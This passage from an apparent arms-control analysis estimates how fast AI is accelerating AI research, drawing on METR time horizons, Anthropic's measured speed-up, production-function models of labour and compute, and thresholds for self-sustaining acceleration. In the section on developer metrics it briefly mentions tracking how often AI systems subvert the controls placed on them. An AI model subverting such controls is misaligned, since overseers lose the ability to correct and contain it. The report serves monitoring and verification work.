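The exponent λ sets how much more progress comes from more experiments, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. At that point the extra experiments just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the result is:

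growth rate of horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If ε and λ/β are constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues infer from the steady growth of both horizons and compute between 2019 and 2025 that ε is constant. They also tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single slope explained about 95% of the variation within the families, after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling the training compute lengthened the horizon by about 37%. They don't regard this as decisive, since there were only two families and the gains seemed to shrink for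 the largest models.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than the trend implies. If returns to compute diminish in the way results from the largest models suggest, the delays are longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would arrive seven years behind the trend instead of two.

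A strict compute cap is the extreme case, in which compute stops growing. The formula then gives a horizon growth rate that eventually settles at zero, and their equation for A gives the growth before then. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency was growing about 3.5-fold a year. If compute freezes and β is 1 (a value chosen here only for illustration), efficiency grows nearly fivefold over the next three years and the horizon doubles. If β is 0.5, the horizon grows 2.6-fold. At the old pace of doubling every seven months, it would have grown 35-fold.

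A state could break out of such a cap by using more compute, for example from hidden chips. Under the same estimates, a training run with ten times the compute would lengthen the horizon about 2.8-fold, even without better algorithms. That's more than the three-year gain under the freeze when β is 1.

Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of the equation for A, so research automation has no effect in their forecast. A state with any number of automated researchers would improve algorithms no faster than ten people with the same experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, since better models would not speed up the research. Because the forecast assumes that compute is the only bottleneck, it is not evidence against the claim that research automation predicts breakout speed.

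An appendix adds human researchers to the model, using an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and experimental compute one-third. If staff numbers keep growing as before, halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of what automation could do under a cap, if AI labour counts like human labour. Ten times the research labour would eventually about double the horizon, while ten times the compute would roughly quadruple it. Research automation would then partly predict a state's breakout speed, but a tenfold difference in chips would matter more than a tenfold difference in labour. The estimate also assumes that labour can keep replacing experiments, which is the argument's fifth premise and is doubtful.

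The compute model fits events since 2024 less well. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post from early 2026, horizons and compute both used to grow about three- to fourfold a year, but horizon growth then rose to about tenfold a year while compute growth did not increase. The post attributes the change mainly to reinforcement learning, which at first needed only a small share of training compute. It predicted that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share had become large. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown yet.

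If this explanation is right, a new training method gave developers about two years of progress without extra compute. A capped state could make a similar gain only by discovering another such method, and its chance of doing so would depend on the quality of its research. The speed-up may also be limited to certain fields. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning.

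### From horizon to breakout speed

Unlike most work inside a laboratory, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear measure of success, and the people whose times set the tasks' lengths had never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real coding jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A job that takes an outsider eight hours might therefore take an insider between about half an hour and an hour and a half. Models also did worse on messier tasks of the same length, though they were improving at about the same rate on messier tasks as on cleaner ones.

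The gap with real work may be much larger than this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with results from work inside Google and OpenAI, including data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). At 80% success, the METR estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

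Those ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from capability index scores instead of testing the models on METR's tasks. Real requests can also be impossible for anyone, whereas people have completed every task in METR's original set at least once. But these differences probably don't explain the whole factor of 30, and a separate test also suggests a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

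Horizons are more useful for comparing two states than for judging one. If METR's human times are all too long, both states' horizons are too long by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. An assessor can convert this ratio into a lag. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a state whose best model has a quarter of its rival's horizon is about seven months behind, which matches Finke's estimate for China. The lag is misleading if one state has trained its models heavily on tasks like METR's, because those models would do better on the test than in the laboratory.

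Even an accurate estimate of the lag gives only the starting positions. To estimate breakout time from a horizon, an assessor also needs to know how much AI speeds up research at each horizon, and the guesses so far have been poor. *METR Time Horizons* suggested that horizons of around six months would probably let companies speed up their internal research about twofold. In November 2026, when the best public models had horizons of about a week, Newsroom America reported that a METR study had found AI might already be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. Anthropic may have stronger models than the public does, but their horizons would have to be about 25 times as long to reach six months.

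## Measuring acceleration inside an AI developer

A long time horizon doesn't guarantee faster research. Researchers may spend the time they save checking the model's work, or their experiments may sit in a queue for chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks also can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, which takes evidence from inside the companies. Records of actual research by people and AI include the time spent on checking and in queues, so they are the most direct evidence an assessor can get about the research speed multiplier.

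Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which has published some of its own measurements and let METR study its internal data in 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason, though both claims are open to dispute.

### What a developer could record

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Several concern oversight, such as how often AI systems subvert the controls on them. The table lists six that relate more directly to speed, along with the effort Chan and colleagues expect each to take and one way it could mislead an assessor.

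| Metric | What it records | Effort | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | Researchers' estimates of how much faster AI makes them | Low | People misjudge their own speed |
| Randomised trials | How people and AI perform on the same kind of work | High | The volunteers or tasks may be untypical |
| Time allocation | How researchers divide their hours between activities | Medium | Time saved on coding may go into checking |
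| Headcount | How many researchers the developer employs | Low | Hiring also speeds up research |
| Compute distribution | How the developer divides its chips between uses | Low | Two teams may use the same chips very differently |
| Capital share | How much research spending goes on capital, such as chips, rather than staff | Low | It also rises when chips get more expensive |

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly. For example, if a laboratory's output doubles while its headcount stays the same, AI is a more likely cause than if headcount had also doubled. They also think outsiders could start estimating headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources, which would help an assessor whose rival doesn't cooperate.

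### Asking researchers how much faster they are

Surveys are the easiest of these measures to carry out, and the uplift they report has risen quickly. wunan, a pseudonymous commenter, cites an early Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of two and a mean of over three. The reported uplift was about four for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had reached about 12 by October.

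Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that an uplift of four, taken literally, would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up in exchange for staff who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post describes this as very unlikely.

Survey respondents may answer a looser question than the one asked. Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour job coding, and AI makes the coding four times as fast. The job now takes five hours, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. But the researcher might still answer "four", because the coding feels four times as fast.

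Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

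METR's own trial in early 2025 gave it reason to distrust self-reports. The trial compared how long software developers took to complete tasks with and without AI tools. The developers thought AI was making them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This is good evidence that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect. The result is a poor guide to current uplift, though, because today's tools are far stronger than those of early 2025.

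A later trial found some speed-up, but METR (2026) regards the data as very weak evidence of the size of the speed-up. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part and which tasks they brought. Its records of time spent were also unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

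Trials like this get harder to run as AI improves. Developers have to do part of the work without AI, and those who would lose the most by that have the strongest reason not to take part. METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 avoided this problem because every participant had AI.

### Counting the work that AI does

An alternative is to measure the work itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three measures: how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the 26% share of AI-led work comes from this publication.

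The published share of AI-led work is compatible with very different labour uplifts. If AI leads 26% of the work, people lead the other 74%. Suppose they lead as much work as they did before AI. If that amount counts as 1, the total is 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times the old amount. But people also use AI on the work they lead. If it lets them do three times as much, the total is 3 ÷ 0.74, or about four times the old amount. Neither figure allows for AI-led work being less valuable.

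Code is easier to count. In the second quarter of 2026, people at Anthropic merged (added to the company's shared code) eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. But Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic models the increase in code implies a researcher uplift of more than two from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree.

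A simple version of such a model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power *s*, where *s* is the importance of coding relative to everything else, and everything else stays the same. With eight times the code:

uplift = 8^s

The uplift is about 2.8 if coding is half of research and 2 if it is a third. Kwa assumes that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the effective increase in code is fourfold rather than eightfold, and the two uplift figures fall to 2 and 1.6.

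Heavy spending on AI agents also shows that researchers find them useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) reads one of OpenAI's published graphs as showing that token use by its heavier users doubled in five weeks of summer 2026. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using about $7,500 worth of tokens a day, though OpenAI's real cost may be a tenth of that.

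The allocation of compute may matter most to an arms-control assessor, because a state preparing a breakout would have to move chips from other uses into research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside study of acceleration inside an AI developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but didn't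 try the unreleased models themselves. METR takes no payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though companies give it tokens.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the team held this view.

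The public part of the evidence is mainly the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index like this estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so that models tested on different benchmarks can share one scale. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, which let it include models that the public never got. It then compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025:

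acceleration = points gained per year after the break ÷ points gained per year before it

The estimated slope after the break was 1.9 times the slope before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. dprkay puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the break. On this scale, Anthropic recently made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

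The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR found most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so an assessor shouldn't treat 1.5 as a lower bound.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper and the 1.9 estimate too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

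All of this concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. Other measures give mixed results. Naam found that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than benchmark extrapolations had implied. METR's time horizons don't clearly show an acceleration either. The doubling time reported in November, about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks between the two dates and the horizons cover every developer. But if overall AI progress had doubled in speed, the horizons should have started doubling much faster.

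The interviews help explain how AI could speed up research that still depended on people. One researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that it tried far more of them with AI. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff saw early signs that it might soon. So if AI did cause most of the acceleration, it did so largely by assisting researchers.

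### Objections to the trend line

One objection is that Anthropic may have made a single large jump instead of moving to a faster pace. The difference matters a great deal for breakout time, because a jump puts a state ahead once, while a faster pace keeps increasing its lead. Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the Opus models before it, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support the view that there was one jump and no change of pace afterwards. The newer internal models don't fit that view. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

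A jump and a faster pace may both have happened. dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the data fitted well if the slope also rose to 1.63 times its earlier value. If the slope instead changes ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to start benefiting from the model, it rises to 1.69 times.

| Analysis of the index | Acceleration |
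|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate | about 1.7 |
| dprkay, jump and new slope at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

The choice of baseline is another weakness. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, so a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes a more specific version of this objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. On this account, Anthropic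 sped up mainly because it got the benefit of reasoning training, about a year after OpenAI did, and AI assistance contributed little. If AI assistance were now doubling the speed of progress everywhere, OpenAI should have sped up a second time.

Several findings support this account. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, on top of a one-off jump in performance. OpenAI's faster pace continued after 2024, so a change in training methods can produce a lasting increase in the pace of improvement. METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and therefore covers OpenAI's acceleration, which could be one reason the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers.

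The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 it published how well 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text from its own codebase. Base models haven't yet had later training such as reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI did speed up a second time on this measure, and reasoning training can't directly explain it because base models haven't had any.

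This doesn't mean OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because prediction error also falls when a developer trains a larger model on more data. A small drop in error may also reflect either a small or a large gain in capability. To use the figure, an assessor would need to know each model's training compute.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR had such data for Anthropic, including training compute in each domain, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Steady growth in compute produces a steady slope, so compute could have steepened the slope only if it had started growing faster around the time of the break. But dprkay points out that Mythos Preview's size could still have caused a one-off jump, even if training compute has grown no faster since.

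Training compute also isn't the only kind. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model with this form:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45

If AI triples a company's labour, progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast with the same experimental compute, or three times as fast if the company triples that compute too. Allowing for growth in Anthropic's experimental compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the company's acceleration. The exact share is uncertain because he infers the growth in compute from Anthropic's incentives. A state under a compute cap couldn't expand its experiments in this way, so Anthropic's acceleration probably overstates how much such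 a state would speed up.

Hiring could also explain the speed-up. One researcher METR quotes called it probably the biggest factor, and another put it among the two biggest. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. As with compute, steady hiring would explain only a steady slope, so it matters here only if Anthropic started hiring faster or hiring better people.

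METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't check the reasoning that attributes the measured acceleration to AI.

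The multiplier depends heavily on how much of the increase is due to AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.8 times as fast. At Tadepalli's share of less than 50%, the multiplier is below 1.5. If nostalgebraist is right, it could be close to 1.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls measure labour uplift rather than overall progress, so they don't contradict a doubling of the overall pace. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI would need to multiply researchers' labour by about ten to double that pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her estimate lends the polls some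 support, but only if progress really has doubled, AI is the main cause, and experiments matter about as much as she assumes.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters had mostly expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz considers the finding several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers had thought too fast.

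How accurate Greenblatt's forecast was depends on which of METR's estimates is right, and one year of data from one company isn't enough to tell. By METR's central estimates, AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast, so he expected well under half of the actual gain. If the total acceleration was only 1.3 times, the low end of what METR considered plausible, then AI made progress about 1.24 times as fast and his forecast was correct.

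Anthropic, which had inside information, was closer. Brinsa recounts that its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. The private report had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean about 1.3. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

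An assessor who relied on the outside forecasts could have badly misjudged how long a breakout would take. Suppose a breakout needs a fixed amount of progress, and a rival expects it to take 12 months because it believes AI makes research 1.2 times as fast. If the real figure is 1.8, the breakout takes eight months. If the rival needs two months to respond, it would then have to discover the breakout within six months instead of ten.

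Newer forecasts predict faster automation. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated the trend in the AI-led share of Anthropic's research from only a few months of data. He projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

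## Converting research automation into research speed when compute is fixed

Todd thinks AI could plausibly do nearly all research by the end of 2027. Even then, a state under a compute cap would gain less from it than Anthropic would, because the state's researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. How much faster research goes depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which is the argument's fifth premise.

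### Labour, chips and research effort

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a production function, a formula that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, E is experimental compute, L is research labour from people and AI, and γ is the weight of compute. F, E and L all start at 1 in the examples below. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

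Suppose AI quadruples research labour, experimental compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weights. If σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of E × L, so research effort doubles. If σ is 0.5, it becomes:

F = 1 / (0.5/E + 0.5/L) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6

This is like a project that spends half its time on researchers' work and half waiting for experiments. AI cuts the time spent on work to a quarter, but the wait stays the same. Even unlimited labour would not shorten the wait, so effort can never more than double. If σ is 0, researchers need labour and compute in fixed proportion, and extra labour without extra compute achieves nothing.

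| Labour uplift | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

The uplift of 12 is the average from Anthropic's Slack polls, and 1,000 is a rough figure for full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, whereas leading companies employ thousands. The choice of σ matters only moderately at an uplift of four, but at full automation research effort could double or grow more than thirtyfold, depending on σ.

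Research effort also has to become progress. Whitfill and Wu's equation for this has the same form as the one behind the time-horizon forecasts, with research effort in place of experimental compute:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = constant × F^λ / A^β

The research speed multiplier at the start is therefore F^λ. When researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. If λ is 0.7, for example, doubling research effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast.

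Automated researchers also take chips away from experiments. In METR's NanoGPT trial, running the agents made up 10% to 30% of the cost of most runs. If a capped state gives its agents a fifth of its research chips to get the fourfold uplift, research effort rises to 1.8 times its old level instead of 2 when σ is 1, and to 1.3 times instead of 1.6 when σ is 0.5. If the agents need half the chips and σ is 0.5, effort falls to 0.9 times its old level, so the state would do better to run fewer agents. The share of compute used by agents is growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

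An assessor could estimate the weights from a developer's budget. If the developer minimises its costs, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. But Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what developers spend running AI for research.

### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade, so how far developers shifted towards chips shows how readily they substitute one for the other. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

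Raw compute may be the wrong input to measure, though. As models grow, an experiment may have to grow with them to teach researchers anything about the next one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the estimate using the number of experiments a developer can run near the scale of its leading models:

number of experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. This version gave a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

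The two results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, developers spent a growing share of their money on compute. If raw compute is the input, developers bought far more of it as it became cheaper, as happens when one input easily replaces another. If experiments are the input, developers spent more on them as they became more expensive, presumably because labour couldn't replace them.

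The data can't settle the matter, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute.

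The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. Adding training compute to the analysis also changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right input. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check, but all the checks share the doubtful assumption about research compute.

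If experiments limit research speed, the kind of cap matters a great deal. A freeze on chips leaves the number of full-scale experiments unchanged, while a limit on the size of training runs increases it. A state that had to shrink its largest runs from 10^26 operations to 10^24, but kept all its research chips, could run 100 times as many full-scale experiments as before. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would limit the size of runs this way, so it would have to rely on its monitoring and ban on research to prevent those experiments.

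Better extrapolation from small experiments would also help a state whose compute is capped. If its automated researchers learned to predict full-scale results from experiments a tenth as large as before, that would be like having ten times as many chips for experiments. An assessor should therefore want to know the smallest experiment a rival trusts to predict full-scale results, though no public benchmark measures this directly.

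Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more about σ, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling may be too small a change, though. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise effort by 41% if σ is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases better, because effort would be multiplied by 3.2 if σ is 1 and by 1.8 if it is 0.5.

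### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The cap limits how fast researchers find better algorithms, and it may also limit how much those algorithms help. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its advantage grows with the size of the training run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining small language models with older methods. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the previous standard design. In small training runs, the transformer and later improvements together cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 8. For a more demanding performance target the factor was 29, and at the training budgets of 2017 it would have been about 77. Most of the later improvements gave much the same benefit at every size.

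Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimate that efficiency has improved 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data (Chinchilla scaling, named after a DeepMind model). For a training run of 10^16 operations, the gain over the same period may have been only about twentyfold.

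If future algorithms also help most at large scale, a compute cap slows progress in two ways. A state can't benefit from an algorithm that needs larger runs than it can carry out. It may also fail to discover the algorithm, because in small experiments the change looks only modestly helpful or even harmful. Automated researchers could generate many such ideas and then discard them after testing.

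Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the state gets more chips.

This matters for the draft treaty, which assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every seven, if compute had stayed at 10^18 operations. At the slower pace, the efficiency of a training run at the legal limit would rise about sevenfold in three years rather than 27-fold. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work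 better than its designers expected, and that banning research would be less necessary. The same reasoning makes hidden chips more valuable, because a state that secretly exceeded the cap could also use efficiency gains that are unavailable below it.

The evidence has large gaps. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, less than a quarter the size of the model in the NanoGPT contest. They left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since 2024. The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is well above the budgets they extrapolated to, so a state at the limit would already get the full benefit of the transformer. It would lose only the gains that require more compute than the limit allows, and nobody knows how large those are.

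Developers may also have found scale-dependent algorithms because they were looking for them. Companies whose training runs grow every year have little reason to search for methods that work best in small runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers under a lasting compute cap would have strong reason to search for them, and that an AI told to improve itself on fixed compute might develop algorithms that use small runs ever more efficiently. University laboratories already do some research of this kind.

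In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that these algorithms weaken the case for such an explosion but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so little of the measured progress would come from scale. This argument may support the companies' own figures, but it doesn't apply to estimates that compare today's models with those of a decade ago, like the one behind the treaty's threefold trend.

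*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, provides the best recent evidence that progress doesn't need ever larger training runs. It reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A forum post the next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), called this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. It is certainly bad news for a cap near 10^26, but the draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, and Anthropic found its algorithms with far more experimental compute than a capped state might have. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

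According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of what looks like algorithmic progress might come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Filtering and generating data takes compute, but a state can also copy or buy data, and a cap on chips wouldn't prevent that.

### When acceleration sustains itself

During a breakout, a capped state's progress will speed up if the loop of AI improving AI gains strength, or settle down after an initial boost if the loop loses strength. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI alone keeps progress accelerating, with no growth in training compute, human labour or other outside inputs. These conditions are similar to those of a state under a strict cap.

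Their condition is a product of three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both grew about threefold a year, so the return is 1. They measure capability as the exponential of the ECI, so one ECI point is one unit of log capability. They use the relation between training compute and ECI scores to estimate that the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

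With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

They compare this with a rough estimate of the uplift from AI so far. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At 9%, one extra point eventually leads to about 0.6 of another point, then 0.3, with later gains shrinking toward zero.

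The true figure may be even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The uplift also applies only to labour, while the condition concerns total research effort. If labour and compute have equal weights and σ is 1, a fourfold uplift in labour only doubles research effort, and the response falls to 4% per point. With the same weights and a σ of 0.5, the response falls to 3% per point.

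The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows the threshold for other growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with the remaining values unchanged.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Basis | Rise in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 42% |
| 2.5-fold a year | Gundlach and colleagues, leading models | 18% |
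| 3-fold a year | Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 15% |
| 10-fold a year | Epoch AI, all methods including later training | 7% |

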